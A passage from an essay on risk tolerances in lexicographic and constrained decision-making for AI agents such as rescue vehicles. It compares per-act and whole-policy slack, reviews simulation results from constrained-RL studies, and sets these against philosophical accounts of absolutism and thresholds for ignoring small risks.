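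When pairwise preferences form a cycle, they don't determine what to choose from a longer list. *Choice by lexicographic semiorders* (Manzini and Mariotti, 2012) therefore applies the criteria to the whole list rather than to pairs. Its filter is like the learner's, except that it also has a threshold on the last criterion.

Eliminating options from the whole list always leaves at least one, so the vehicle doesn't cycle among x, y and z when all three are available. But the switch from z to y remains. It violates the weak axiom of revealed preference, a standard condition in economics under which an agent that chooses y when z is available should never choose z when y is available. Manzini and Mariotti show that, with enough criteria, a lexicographic semiorder can reproduce any pattern of choices between pairs, including any cycle. A vehicle with only two criteria is more predictable, but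 an observer who didn't know its criteria could not use its pairwise choices to rule out a lexicographic semiorder.

### Can a safer option make a riskier one wrong?

A deontologist might reply that there is a good reason to switch from z to y. When only y and z are available, someone must face a risk of at least 0.8 per cent, and choosing z adds 0.7 percentage points. When x is also available, the whole 1.5 per cent is avoidable. The risk on z is the same in both cases, but imposing it is harder to justify when x is available.

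Lee-Stronach provides a framework for this reply by distinguishing Option Absolutism, on which an act is forbidden because of what it is, from Relational Absolutism, on which it may be forbidden partly because of what else the agent could have done. Under a relational rule against adding more than 1 per cent to the unavoidable risk, z is permissible when the alternative is y and wrong when it is x. This also removes the contradiction from the cycle, because taking z when x is available is morally a different act from taking z when x isn't.

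Ordinary morality contains similar judgements. Someone may injure an attacker when they have no escape, but not when they could easily walk away. Likewise, Tenenbaum's diner may save just one person, but not if they could save two instead. A new option can therefore make a previously permissible one wrong without any inconsistency.

A fixed tolerance also responds to new options as this defence requires. A new route changes the limit only if its V is lower than that of every other route, and then the limit becomes stricter. Adding a more dangerous route changes nothing unless the vehicle takes it. Alcaraz's percentage tolerance fails this requirement because adding a much worse action loosened it, which is hard to justify morally.

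However, this defence is weaker than it looks, because staying parked (x) saves nobody, whereas walking away from the attacker protects the person as well as injuring him would. Lee-Stronach likewise compares Moral Dominance to a requirement of necessity, and applies it only to acts that are equally good. Under the tolerance, staying parked rules out route z even though z saves nine people, and would still rule it out if z saved nine thousand. The tolerance may also allow a more dangerous act when a safer one would do the same good.

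A deontologist who defends the switch therefore has to hold that a risk counts as avoidable even if the only way to avoid it is to let everyone die. An absolutist could accept this, but not a traditional one. Lee-Stronach quotes the philosophers Frank Jackson and Michael Smith, who interpret the absolutism of Kant and the Catholic tradition as forbidding certain kinds of act whatever the alternatives. The claim is harder for a moderate to accept, because moderates hold that the good an act does helps justify it.

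The reversal between y and z comes from the slack, because a strict order is also relational but produces no reversals. A strict order makes any act that fails to minimise V wrong, so opening route x makes both y and z wrong. But the vehicle always ranks the three routes by V, so y is better than z whether or not x is open. Lee-Stronach proves that a strict rule can satisfy all his conditions for an adequate theory of risk, including Moral Dominance.

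The appeal to safer options doesn't help with the drawbridge. Staying parked is possible with or without the bridge, so the lowest V is zero in both cases and the bridge adds no safer option. The chance that the bridge is up lowers the bystander's risk from 2 per cent to 1 per cent, but it also halves the expected benefit. And if the bridge turns out to be down, she faces the full 2 per cent risk that the vehicle would not impose when there was no bridge. A vehicle that applied its tolerance again at that point would turn back, so it would set out every time and never complete a journey.

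The defence doesn't explain the two vehicles at the junction either, since both can take the same roads. If the vehicles may not randomise, the people in the market are safe from the western one only because it has already endangered someone else on the way.

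## Does the tolerance cover one act or a whole course of action?

A per-act tolerance applies in every state, so an agent can use all of it many times over one course of action, whereas a whole-policy tolerance limits the total the agent can use. Converting one into the other requires knowing how quickly small per-act tolerances add up.

### From one act to many

Let η again be the per-act slack. Each Q-value for V assumes the safest actions afterwards, so the agent's first choice adds at most η to the total. In the next state the agent applies the filter again and may add another η, which counts as γη because it comes one step later. The step after that may add γ²η, and so on. If S is the sum of all these additions, then

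S = η + γη + γ²η + … = η + γS, and so S = η / (1 − γ).

The designer must set each act's slack to η = (1 − γ)δ, the formula given earlier, to keep S within δ. If γ is 0.99, each act gets a slack of 0.01 when δ is 1 and 0.0001 when δ is 0.01. Wray and colleagues call this a worst-case guarantee because it assumes that the agent picks the worst action its slack allows in every state. They add that a designer can relax it in practice.

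The same series gives the largest total shortfall that a per-act tolerance can allow. Skalse and colleagues prove that their value-based learner ends up at most τ/(1 − γ) short of the best primary value, apart from an error that vanishes as learning goes on. A tolerance of 0.01 with γ at 0.99 can therefore allow one expected violation. They show that no smaller bound holds in general, using an environment with one state and two actions. In terms of violations, one action is harmless and the other adds τ expected violations, and both return the agent to the same state. The harmful action always passes the filter because taking it once adds only τ, so the agent takes it at every step if it brings any benefit.

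Discounting also understates the total. An agent that adds 0.01 expected violations at each of 1,000 steps causes ten violations on average, but with γ at 0.99 their discounted total is just under 1. If γ equals 1, so that V is a true count, the bound becomes infinite and the total grows with every step. The designer would then need to know the maximum number of steps, N, and give each step a slack of δ/N.

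### A fresh tolerance at every junction

Whole-policy tolerances can also add up if the agent plans more than once. Suppose a rescue vehicle with a tolerance of 1 per cent will pass five junctions. Each has a shortcut with a 0.8 per cent risk of killing a bystander, and the shortcuts save ten, nine, eight, seven and six people, in that order. If the vehicle plans once and commits to the plan without randomising, it takes the first shortcut, then stays on the safe road, because a second shortcut would bring V to 1.6 per cent.

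Now suppose the vehicle replans at each junction, as it might when roads keep closing. At the second junction, the lowest V from there on is still zero, so the limit is again 1 per cent, and the vehicle takes the best remaining shortcut, which is the one at that junction. The same happens at the other three. By the end, the vehicle has run a total risk of 4 per cent, although every plan was within the limit.

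The vehicle can avoid this by carrying forward its remaining tolerance, which is 0.2 per cent after the first shortcut. It then has to remember the risks it has already taken. By contrast, *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) explains that an agent in an ordinary Markov decision process never needs its history to act optimally.

Carrying the remaining tolerance forward means counting past risks even when they harmed nobody. If the vehicle took the first shortcut and hurt nobody, the people stranded beyond the second could reasonably ask why a danger that is already over should prevent their rescue. But if the vehicle stopped counting each risk once it had passed without harm, the limit would have no effect until someone died.

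### One limit for the whole journey

Pineda, Wray and Zilberstein returned to the lexicographic model in 2015 and, according to Miura and colleagues, showed that a planner can find an exact solution to the whole-policy problem by solving a series of constrained problems. It takes the objectives in order of priority, and each result sets a limit for the problems that follow.

Pineda and colleagues solved each of these problems by linear programming, which optimizes a weighted sum under conditions that are also weighted sums. The unknowns, x(s, a), are the expected number of times the agent takes action a in state s. V is the sum of these numbers, each multiplied by the violations the action brings, and B is the corresponding sum for benefits. One group of conditions makes the agent leave each state as often as it enters, except for the start and the goal. Another condition keeps V within the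 limit. The solution gives a policy under which the agent in state s takes action a with probability x(s, a) divided by the total of these numbers over all actions in s.

Filtering act by act excludes too much, and Pineda and colleagues found that the resulting policy can be arbitrarily worse than the best one. For example, let δ be 0.01 and γ be 0.99, so that each act has a slack of 0.0001. Suppose the vehicle's only real choice, at the start of its journey, is whether to take a shortcut that saves a hundred people but carries a risk of 0.005. The shortcut would use half of the journey's tolerance, and nothing else would use any. But the filter excludes it because its risk is fifty times the slack for one act. The filter would still exclude the shortcut if it saved a million people, so there is no limit to how much worse the policy can be.

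Raising the per-act tolerance to 0.005 would allow the shortcut, but on a journey with a hundred such shortcuts it would allow an undiscounted V of 0.5. A per-act tolerance suits a journey only if the designer knows roughly how many chances to take risks the journey will offer.

### What happened in simulation

Miura and colleagues compared the two approaches on three kinds of simulated task, using the 2015 algorithm of Wray and colleagues for the per-act version:

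- **Racing.** A car has to finish in as few steps as possible, then change its velocity as little as possible, then avoid unsafe places. Safety comes last here.
- **Search and rescue.** A vehicle looks for one survivor on a grid and brings her to safety. Time comes first and fuel second. One survivor's location is known, and some other squares have a 5, 10 or 20 per cent chance of containing one.
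- **Hybrid driving.** A car chooses its route and decides when to run its petrol engine. Travel time comes first, followed by costs such as energy use and the number of times the engine switches on or off.

In the search-and-rescue task, time and fuel use changed abruptly as the per-act slack increased. The whole-policy planner, which could randomise, traded time for fuel savings more gradually. The same numerical slack was stricter when applied to the whole policy, because it had to cover every act together. With enough slack, both planners minimised fuel use.

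On one racing track, the per-act planner failed to give up any time for the other two objectives, although its scores on those were not much worse. On the other two tracks, the planners had similar scores, but the per-act planner's fluctuated more. With three objectives, scores can fluctuate under either approach, because more slack on time can permit a smoother drive, which then sets a tighter limit when the planner turns to avoiding unsafe places. With only V and B, an exact planner cannot have this problem, because a larger δ never reduces the greatest attainable B.

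None of these results comes close to an arbitrarily large loss, which requires a huge benefit that depends on a single risky act. Such acts may be rare on a race track, but they are the ones for which moderate deontologists want a threshold.

Solving the whole-policy problem exactly can be slow, because the linear program covers every state. Miura and colleagues therefore developed a search that generates only the states that look relevant. On a track with 74,636 states and a slack of 1, the full program took about 813 seconds and the fastest version of the search took 26 seconds. On the larger rescue grids, some with almost 90 million states, the full program solved no instances within an hour, while the versions of the search solved between 17 and 28 of the 30 random instances in each setting. The advantage mostly disappeared on another track, where the search had to generate more than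 half of the states.

### Tossing a coin over a constraint

In the two-path example, where the shadow price was the benefit of the forbidden path, the best policy took that path 30 per cent of the time. Randomising helps because risks come in lumps that rarely add up to exactly the tolerance. Suppose the vehicle has a tolerance of 1 per cent and can take any combination of three shortcuts:

| Shortcut | Added V | Lives saved | Lives saved per 0.1% of V |
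|---|---|---|---|
| North | 0.6% | 12 | 2.0 |
| East | 0.5% | 9 | 1.8 |
| South | 0.5% | 8.5 | 1.7 |

Without randomising, the vehicle does best by taking the eastern and southern shortcuts, which use the whole 1 per cent and save 17.5 people. The northern shortcut saves the most people for its risk, but combining it with either of the others would exceed the limit. If the vehicle may randomise, it always takes the northern shortcut and takes the eastern one four times out of five. This saves 19.2 people on average, and the total risk is still 1 per cent.

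The random policy is also easier to find. The planner ranks the shortcuts by lives saved per unit of risk, accepts them in that order until the tolerance runs out, and randomises whether to take the last one. Without randomising, it has to look for the best combination, and thirty shortcuts have more than a billion combinations. This is the knapsack problem of choosing the most valuable set of items under a weight limit. It is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case in a time that grows only moderately with the problem's size. Miura and colleagues credit Pineda and colleagues with showing that finding the best policy without randomisation is NP-hard for lexicographic problems with slack. They note that such a policy may still be worth finding when people need to interpret it.

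Whether a deontologist could accept the coin toss depends on the options it decides between. If taking a shortcut with a 0.5 per cent risk is permissible, tossing a coin to decide whether to take it seems permissible too. But in the moral version of the two-path example, the forbidden path was certain to involve a violation. Suppose the surgeon in Transplant draws one of a hundred lots and will kill the healthy patient if it is the marked one. This policy has a V of 0.01, so a whole-policy tolerance of 0.01 permits it.

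If the surgeon draws the marked lot, he has to knowingly kill his patient. The draw gives him no new reason to do so. An absolutist would forbid the killing, and so would a moderate, because five lives are too few to justify it.

On Tenenbaum's account of acts, the surgeon kills the patient if the marked lot comes up, whereas an ambulance driver who exposes a pedestrian to a 1 per cent risk of death only endangers someone. This gives the patient more to complain about than the pedestrian, even though each has the same chance of dying. The surgeon's draw also differs from the coin that the boater in Tenenbaum's case may toss to choose between two bays. The coin gives two groups a fair chance of a rescue that both need, while the lots only keep the surgeon's average within a quota.

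The drawbridge in the earlier example diluted a risk in the same way, but the surgeon can still refuse after the draw. A per-act filter would make him refuse, because killing the patient then has a V of 1. The per-act tolerance is therefore closer to deontology here, although it is worse at limiting the total risk. A designer could use both. The filter would first remove every act whose own added risk is too high, and the constrained problem would then be solved with the remaining acts.

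### A hundred risks of 1 per cent

Moral philosophers have the same difficulty with risk thresholds. Suppose an act is permissible whenever its chance of violating a constraint, such as the one against killing, is at most 1 per cent. Someone who performs a hundred such acts, each with an independent 1 per cent risk, has about a 63 per cent chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of violating the constraint at least once. Each act is permissible by itself, but it is hard to believe that a course of action with a 63 per cent chance of killing someone is permissible too.

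Jackson and Smith use this kind of case against absolutism. Two people are each very unlikely to be innocent, so a theory with a risk threshold permits acting against either. But the chance that at least one of them is innocent may exceed the threshold. If the threshold is 5 per cent and each person has a 4 per cent chance of being innocent, the chance that at least one is innocent is about 7.8 per cent. The theory then seems to permit acting against each person but forbid acting against both.

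Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008), in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty*, answer that constraints protect individual persons and not groups. If the evidence against X and the evidence against Y are each strong enough, there is no third party called "X and Y" whom the joint action could wrong. The status of the joint action depends entirely on its parts, so the figure of 7.8 per cent has no moral significance of its own. They argue similarly that a legal system will foreseeably punish some innocent people, but doesn't intentionally violate the constraint as long as the evidence meets the standard in every case.

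This answer calls for a separate limit for each person, so it supports neither a per-act tolerance nor a whole-policy one. Suppose the vehicle makes a hundred trips, each with a 1 per cent risk of killing someone. If each trip endangers a different bystander, nobody faces more than a 1 per cent risk, but if every trip endangers the same resident, she faces a 63 per cent risk. Anyone who thinks that constraints protect individuals should find the second case worse. A per-act filter treats the two cases alike. A whole-policy limit counts the first as worse, because the expected number of deaths is 1 with a hundred bystanders and only 0.63 with one resident, who can die only once. To follow Aboodi and colleagues, a designer would have to give the agent a separate V for each person, but a vehicle can seldom identify the people in the street.

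Their answer also seems to make large numbers of deaths too easy to accept. A case in Barrington's *Deontological decision theory* (2022) can be extended to show this. A clinician may ignore any risk below one in 500,000. An ordinary vaccine dose has a one in 100 million chance of killing the patient. The clinician adds a chemical that turns the dose pink and raises the risk a hundredfold, to one in a million. Because both risks are small enough to ignore, the clinician has no reason to prefer the ordinary dose. Barrington considers this plainly wrong even for a single patient.

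With a million patients, the ordinary vaccine has about a 1 per cent chance of killing anyone, and the pink one has about a 63 per cent chance. Yet no patient's own risk is above the threshold. A tolerance of 0.1 expected deaths for the whole policy would exclude the pink vaccine, which kills one patient on average, but allow the ordinary one, which kills 0.01. Aboodi and colleagues could still say that the clinician should choose the ordinary vaccine for some other reason, such as the lives it saves, but they could not say that the constraint applies because there are so many patients.

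### Where one act ends and the next begins

Whether a threshold permits an act can also depend on how finely someone divides the possibilities. Barrington imagines two military commanders, Boris and Doris, who each have an absolute duty not to kill civilians and want to test a missile. Each missile has a 0.004 chance of going astray, and both commanders ignore any possibility with a probability below 0.003. If Boris's missile goes astray, it will hit a building with 100 people in it. Since 0.004 is above the threshold, he must not fire. If Doris's missile goes astray, it will hit one of two buildings, one with 99 people in it and the other with 101. The chance of hitting each building is 0.002, so she ignores both possibilities and fires. Any risk, however large, would pass if it were split among enough outcomes.

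A defender could lower the threshold as the number of possibilities grows. Barrington replies with a third commander, Morris, whose missile has slightly less than a 0.003 chance of going astray, so he may fire. Suppose Morris will also win one of many different prizes if the test succeeds. Each successful outcome is then very improbable, and the threshold has to be much lower or all of them will be ignored. But the lower threshold means the risk of an accident is no longer ignored, so Morris may not fire, even though the prizes only make firing more attractive.

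A tolerance avoids this problem because V adds up the risk over all outcomes before the filter applies. The expected number of deaths is 0.4 for both Boris and Doris. Barrington's own proposal, Filtered Maximization, has much the same form as the learner's rule. It assigns outcomes a "duty value", filters out acts whose expected duty value is too low, and chooses the remaining act with the highest expected value. Barrington offers it as a model of absolutism, which fits the earlier comparison between a tolerance and an absolutist's risk threshold.

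But the total that a per-act tolerance allows depends on how the designer divides up time. Suppose the tolerance is 0.0001 per decision and a journey takes ten minutes. If the vehicle makes one decision a minute, it can add at most 0.001 to V. If it makes one a second, it can add up to 0.06, even if it drives along the same streets in the same way.

Wray and colleagues' formula corrects for this if the designer also adjusts γ. With δ at 1, a γ of 0.99 per minute gives a slack of 0.01 per minute. The equivalent γ per second is about 0.99983, which gives a slack of about 0.00017 per second, or 0.01 over a minute. The total is now the same, but the filter may still treat a sudden manoeuvre differently. Swerving across a pavement takes about a second, and if it adds a risk of 0.001, it passes the filter when the vehicle decides once a minute and fails when it decides once a second. A deontologist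 would find this hard to justify. People usually count acts by what someone is trying to do, such as driving a patient to hospital, and how often a computer updates its choice has no moral significance.

A whole-policy tolerance doesn't depend on the length of a step, but the designer has to decide where the course of action begins and ends. It could be one journey, the vehicle's working life or everything a fleet does. Suppose a vehicle makes 10,000 journeys, and on each it can take the ring road, at a V of 0.001, or the main road, at 0.003. A tolerance of 0.01 per journey would let it take the main road every time, which would kill about twenty more bystanders than always taking the ring road. If the same 0.01 had to cover all 10,000 journeys, the vehicle could take the main road only five times.

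## What happens as the tolerance approaches zero?

A rescue vehicle that must commit to one of its three original routes takes the ring road at every tolerance below 0.002, so a tolerance of 0.001 already amounts to a strict order. Other vehicles get closer to a strict order as the tolerance shrinks without reaching it, and some behave quite differently at zero than at any tolerance above it.

### When the agent knows every value

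Suppose an agent chooses from a finite list of policies and knows V and B for each. Let g be the gap between the lowest V and the next lowest. Any tolerance below g admits only the policies with the lowest V, as a strict order does. For the three routes, g is 0.002.

A large enough weight has the same effect. Let R be the largest extra benefit any policy offers over the strict choice. A policy that fails to minimise V loses at least wg in the weighted sum and gains at most R, so the strict choice wins at any weight above R/g. If several policies tie for the lowest V, both rules select the one with the highest B. The market street saves seven more people than the ring road, so any weight above 7 ÷ 0.002, or 3,500, is enough. The actual limit is 3 ÷ 0.002, or 1,500, because the main road, which adds the least risk, saves only three more people than the ring road.

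If the vehicle may randomise, there is no smallest gap. With a tolerance of 0.0005, the vehicle takes the main road a quarter of the time, and it still does so occasionally at any smaller positive tolerance. A weight above 1,500 makes it take the ring road every time. In a finite problem with randomisation, a finite weight can therefore reproduce a strict order exactly, while a positive tolerance may only approach it.

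No single weight does this in every problem. If roadworks left the main road with a V of 0.001001, one in a million above the ring road's, the weight would have to exceed three million. The vehicle may meet two roads whose risks are too close together for whatever weight or tolerance the designer fixed in advance.

High stakes can also override a weight, but not a tolerance. At a weight of three million, the vehicle would still kill a bystander to save four million people, but at a tolerance of 0.001 it would stay parked however many people died.

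Lowering a tolerance and raising a moral threshold therefore both lead to the strict order, but they remove exceptions in opposite sequences. If a moderate deontologist raises the threshold from 1,000 lives to 100,000, the journey that saves a hundred people at a V of 0.005 becomes impermissible, because it would now have to save 500, but the certain killing that saves a million remains permissible. A tolerance of 0.01 permits the journey and forbids the killing, and a tolerance of 0.001 forbids both. Janik's case is one of the last exceptions a moderate gives up on the way to absolutism, but a small tolerance never permits it.

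### A price with no ceiling

The shadow price of the tolerance may rise without limit if the options form a continuous range. Suppose the vehicle can set its speed s anywhere from 0 to 1, with B = s and V = s². The lowest V is zero, at a standstill. With a tolerance of δ, the vehicle can drive at up to √δ, so the greatest benefit is √δ. The shadow price is the slope of this benefit with respect to δ, which is 1/(2√δ).

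| Tolerance δ | Greatest benefit | Shadow price |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 5 |
| 0.0001 | 0.01 | 50 |
| 0.000001 | 0.001 | 500 |

A vehicle that maximises s − ws² drives at a speed s of 1/(2w). This is above zero for every weight w, so no weight makes the vehicle stand still, whereas a strict order does.

As the tolerance shrinks, the number of lives lost per unit of risk removed rises, which can make the total loss seem larger than it is. Reducing the tolerance from 0.0001 to zero loses only 0.01 lives, because less and less risk remains to be removed.

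In other cases the loss doesn't shrink as the tolerance approaches zero. Suppose five people are stranded across a flooded road, safe for as long as they need to wait. Crossing now carries a 1 per cent risk of killing a bystander, and each minute of waiting halves the risk. With a tolerance of one in a million, the vehicle can cross after 14 minutes and save all five. It can save them at any positive tolerance if it waits long enough. At zero tolerance, which is a strict order, it never crosses, because V is zero only if it stays put.

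### When the agent has to learn the values

A learner has only estimates of V, and this makes exact ties a problem. Suppose two roads carry the same risk, but one saves two people and the other saves nine. A strict order should select the second road. Let each estimate of V have an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation σ. The difference between the two estimates then has a standard deviation of σ√2. The second road passes the filter if its estimated V exceeds the other's by no more than τ, which happens with probability

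Φ( τ / (σ√2) ),

where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below x. The probability is 50 per cent when τ is zero, 92 per cent when τ is 2σ and 99.8 per cent when τ is 4σ.

At zero tolerance, the vehicle has a 50 per cent chance of saving the other seven people. More experience doesn't help, because the chance is the same even when σ is a thousand times smaller. The probability also stays constant if τ and σ shrink at the same rate. For it to approach 100 per cent, τ has to shrink more slowly than σ. For example, if σ falls in proportion to 1/√n after n trials, τ could fall in proportion to 1/n^¼.

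Skalse and colleagues explain that the mistake can also be permanent. If the tolerance shrinks too fast, the learner may never stop wrongly excluding an action when it updates its values for the lower objectives, and the values of all earlier states then omit that action's benefit. They suggest linking the tolerance to how quickly the Q-values are changing, and conjecture that this could guarantee convergence to a strict policy with high probability, but they did not investigate it.

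A tolerance that is too large lets through roads with real differences in V. With τ at 4σ, a road whose true V is higher by σ passes about 98 per cent of the time, and the gap has to reach 8σ before the pass rate falls to 0.2 per cent. To be that reliable about both ties and real differences, the learner has to reduce σ to an eighth of the real gap.

For the ring road and the main road, that means an error of 0.00025. A learner that estimated the main road's V by counting deaths would need about 48,000 trips. It would kill about 144 bystanders on those trips, so the trips would have to be simulated. If the two roads differed by one in a million, it would need about 64 billion trips on each. A designer can specify a strict order for such a vehicle, but the vehicle could not feasibly gather enough experience to follow it reliably.

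### A condition that excludes ties

Skalse and colleagues' Theorem 1 gives conditions under which their value-based learner converges to a strictly lexicographic policy. The numbers of states and actions must be finite, the rewards bounded, and the learner must try every action in every state infinitely often. The fifth condition concerns the tolerance:

0 < τ < min | qᵢ(s, a) − qᵢ(s, a′) |.

Here qᵢ is the true long-run value on objective i, and the minimum runs over all objectives, all states and all pairs of different actions. If any two actions tie on any objective in any state, the minimum is zero and no tolerance meets the condition. If no two actions tie, a strict filter on V leaves exactly one action in each state. Read literally, the theorem therefore covers only problems in which the secondary objective, B, never affects the choice.

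The proof uses the condition only to show that, after some time, the actions that pass the filter with slack are exactly those that would pass a strict filter on the true values. For this, τ has to be positive and smaller than the smallest *non-zero* difference, so that is probably what the condition should be. Suppose this difference is g and τ is g/2. Once every estimate is off by less than g/4, actions tied for best appear to differ by less than g/2, so they all pass. An action that is worse by g or more appears worse by more than g/2, so it fails. Skalse and colleagues discuss two actions with equal values elsewhere in the paper, so they presumably did not mean to exclude ties.

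Even with this correction, the designer would have to know g before training. Skalse and colleagues call the condition "quite strong" for a similar reason. The designer can use their bound of τ/(1 − γ) on the primary shortfall without knowing g. The same bound applies to the shortfall on the second objective, measured against what a strictly lexicographic policy achieves.

No such bound exists for a third objective. Suppose a car ranks collisions first, traffic rules second and comfort third. A tiny tolerance might admit an action that is very slightly worse for collisions, slightly better for traffic rules and terrible for comfort. Reducing the tolerance would make no difference to comfort until the tolerance was small enough to exclude that action.

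### Why the policy-gradient learner needs some slack

The policy-gradient method needs a policy strictly inside the limit, a requirement known as Slater's condition. The vehicle with an adjustable speed fails this condition when the tolerance is zero, because it must maximise its speed s subject to s² ≤ 0. The learner subtracts a penalty and maximises s − λs², which peaks at s = 1/(2λ). That speed is above zero for every multiplier λ, so the vehicle always exceeds the limit slightly and λ never stops growing.

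With a tolerance of 0.0001, the speed settles at 0.01 and λ at 50, the shadow price from the table. λ stays finite because standing still now leaves 0.0001 to spare. In general, λ can't exceed the benefit gained over the safest policy divided by the amount that policy leaves to spare. Here that limit is 0.01 ÷ 0.0001, or 100.

Slater's condition is sufficient but not necessary for the multiplier to stay bounded as the tolerance approaches zero. When the vehicle randomises between the three routes, a multiplier of 1,500 is enough to enforce the strict limit with no tolerance. But a designer can't generally count on such a bound when the condition fails.

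Skalse and colleagues assume that the policy-gradient learner's tolerance shrinks faster than the slowest of the learning rates. They advise nearly the opposite for the value-based learner, whose tolerance has to shrink more slowly than the errors because it protects tied actions from noise. The final guarantee for the policy-gradient learner contains no tolerance, but it still allows for errors that arise because a neural network may not represent the best policy or its value exactly.

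### Three experiments from 2022

Skalse and colleagues tested one value-based learner and two policy-gradient learners on three simulated tasks, with ten training runs per learner on each task. The learners had to minimise a cost first and maximise a reward second:

- **CartSafe.** The agent balances a pole on a moving cart. It earns more reward the higher the pole is, and incurs a cost when the cart leaves a safe region.
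- **GridNav.** The agent crosses a large grid to reach a goal quickly, and incurs a cost when it enters an unsafe square. At each step there is a 10 per cent chance that it moves in a random direction.
- **Intersection.** The agent drives a car through dense traffic. It earns 10 for reaching its destination and incurs a cost of 1 for each collision.

For comparison, they trained three existing methods with fixed limits, such as an average cost of at most 10 in CartSafe.

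In CartSafe, all the lexicographic learners became fairly safe. The value-based learner earned the most reward among the safer methods, while the policy-gradient learners reduced the cost further but earned less. The value-based learner still left the safe region at times. Because the task allows a high reward without leaving that region, these lapses came from imperfect learning rather than a conflict between the objectives.

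In GridNav, the value-based learner was the safest method and earned no reward. It mostly stayed near its starting square. The policy-gradient learners were about as safe as two of the three methods with fixed limits and earned the most reward.

The value-based learner's tolerance may help explain this. It was 5 per cent of the best Q-value in GridNav and Intersection, and 0.1 per cent in CartSafe. If the safest action has an expected cost of zero, a percentage of that cost is also zero, so the learner has no slack. Near a starting square with no danger within reach, it would follow a strict order, and tiny errors in its estimates could exclude the moves that lead to the goal. Skalse and colleagues did not test this explanation.

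In Intersection, every method had about as many collisions as an agent acting at random, yet they all learned to earn more reward. Skalse and colleagues say that the lexicographic learners "fail gracefully" in such cases, because they can still improve on the second objective when the first is too difficult. A deontologist would object that the car has become better at reaching its destination without learning to avoid collisions. A strict order can't prevent this, because it only compares the available options. If a learner can't tell which actions are safer, the order doesn't require it to stop driving.

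In a separate study, Skalse and colleagues varied the value-based learner's slack in CartSafe from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2 and found that it affected performance only gradually. Zero slack did not cause an abrupt failure in this task, but they tested nothing between 0 and 0.2, so the study provides little evidence about very small tolerances. The networks were also small, with no hidden layers in GridNav. Better learners might do much better on all three tasks, although with no tolerance they would still lose half of all exact ties between two actions.

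### Huemer's case against zero tolerance

Even if an agent's estimates were perfect, a strict order would let negligible differences in risk determine its choices. In *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, Huemer (2010) argues that this makes strict priority unacceptable as a moral rule.

Under zero risk tolerance, a person must avoid any act that might break an absolute rule, however much good it would do. But any act might break a promise that the person has forgotten, so someone who thinks promises are absolute has to conclude that every act is wrong.

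On his blog, Fake Nous, Huemer adds the example of a deadly disease. Going near someone while knowing that it would infect and kill them would be murder. There is always some chance of carrying such a disease, so with zero tolerance no one may go near anyone else. Courts would also have to close, since any conviction might punish an innocent person.

The argument also applies outside deontology. Derek Parfit suggested that no quantity of lesser goods could make up for losing one of the best things in life, such as Mozart's music. Huemer imagines a donor choosing between an art school and a charity that would greatly improve many lives barely worth living. With zero tolerance, any chance of producing a new masterpiece outweighs any amount of help for these people. Since almost anyone might produce a masterpiece with enough training, all charitable giving could go to art.

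A strict lexicographic learner avoids part of this objection because it always has a permitted option, the one with the lowest risk. But if staying parked has a V of zero, the learner will never leave the garage, much as the GridNav learner seldom left its starting square.

An absolutist could try to save zero tolerance by restricting what counts as a violation. According to the doctrine of double effect, intentionally harming the innocent is wrong in a way that harming them as a foreseen side effect is not. People seem to know their own intentions, so they could often be certain of obeying an absolute rule against intentional harm. If V counted only intended killings, all three routes to the flood would tie at zero, and the vehicle would take the market street because that route saves the most people.

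Huemer replies that people may have unconscious intentions, though he thinks the absolutist could deal with this by counting only conscious ones. His more serious objection concerns whether the victim is innocent. He imagines a pilot who bombs a city to frighten the enemy into surrendering. The pilot says he never intended to harm *innocent* people, because his plan would have worked just as well if everyone in the city had been a soldier. To reject this excuse, the absolutist has to say that intentionally harming people is wrong if there is good reason to believe they are innocent. The absolutist must then say how probable their innocence has to be, which brings back the problem of risk.

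Huemer also rejects a risk threshold between 0 and 1, because acts that each meet the threshold can violate it when taken together. He prefers a moderate view that uses the multiplicative model, which Tenenbaum disputes. That model gives a weighted sum, not a tolerance, so Huemer's argument against the strict order doesn't support adding slack to that order.

### Ignoring very small risks

Lee-Stronach (2018), in *Morality Under Risk*, defends strict priorities against this kind of argument. Critics often represent strict priorities by giving a violation infinite disvalue. Any risk of a violation then makes an act infinitely bad, so a 1 per cent risk is no better than a 50 per cent risk. Lee-Stronach instead compares expected values in lexicographic order, as in the two-part utilities derived from the Safety First axiom, so a smaller risk is better than a larger one.

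He illustrates what remains of the problem with an official who has to decide whether to raise the speed limit for self-driving cars. Pedestrian safety comes first and passengers' satisfaction second. In one version of the case, a higher limit would almost certainly make pedestrians more careful:

| Option | Chance that pedestrians are careless | Safety value if they are | Expected safety value | Satisfaction |
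|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the limit | 0.001 | −1,000 | −1 | 1 |
| Keep the limit | 0.45 | −2 | −0.9 | −1 |

The official has to keep the limit, because −0.9 is slightly better than −1. A one-in-a-thousand chance decides the choice, and the passengers' satisfaction would not count however large it was.

Lee-Stronach proposes that the official should ignore any possibility that is far less likely than the most likely one. His example cut-off is odds of 1 to 99. If she raises the limit, the odds of carelessness are only 1 to 999, so she ignores that possibility. The expected safety value of raising the limit becomes zero, and she should raise it.

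The cut-off can vary with the situation. The right one would do most for safety if the official followed it as a rule, given her limited time, evidence and judgement. Passengers' satisfaction only breaks ties between cut-offs, so she may not choose a higher one just to please them. This preserves safety's priority, but it makes the cut-off depend on her limitations. Lee-Stronach concedes that the problem may return for more capable agents, which could take very small probabilities into account. A vehicle that has already calculated a risk of 0.001 accurately doesn't become safer by ignoring it. His justification therefore resembles the case for a tolerance that absorbs errors and should disappear when the estimates become perfect.

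His other version of absolutism, in which each additional good counts for less, needs no cut-off. Its priority holds when comparing certain outcomes, but not when comparing a certain outcome with a remote chance. In *How to Model Lexical Priority*, the philosopher Martin Smith (2025) objects that such a model values people's well-being unequally, since one person's headache matters less if many others have one too.

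In Smith's main example, a short drive to buy painkillers for a friend with a headache has a one in ten million chance of killing someone. Under a strict order, that chance is enough to forbid the drive. Smith understands the priority of life to mean that a headache matters morally only if the agent has taken appropriate precautions against causing a death. He suggests that precautions can be appropriate even if a tiny, or "de minimis", risk remains. His rule removes every outcome whose probability is below a threshold, adjusts the other probabilities to add up to 1, and then applies the strict order. With a threshold of one in five million, the drive is permissible.

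Smith thinks that even an ideal agent, with unlimited time and attention, might need to ignore tiny risks, because if every remote chance of death counted, relieving a headache would never matter to anyone. On his account, a margin for small risks could therefore remain even after the estimates became perfect.

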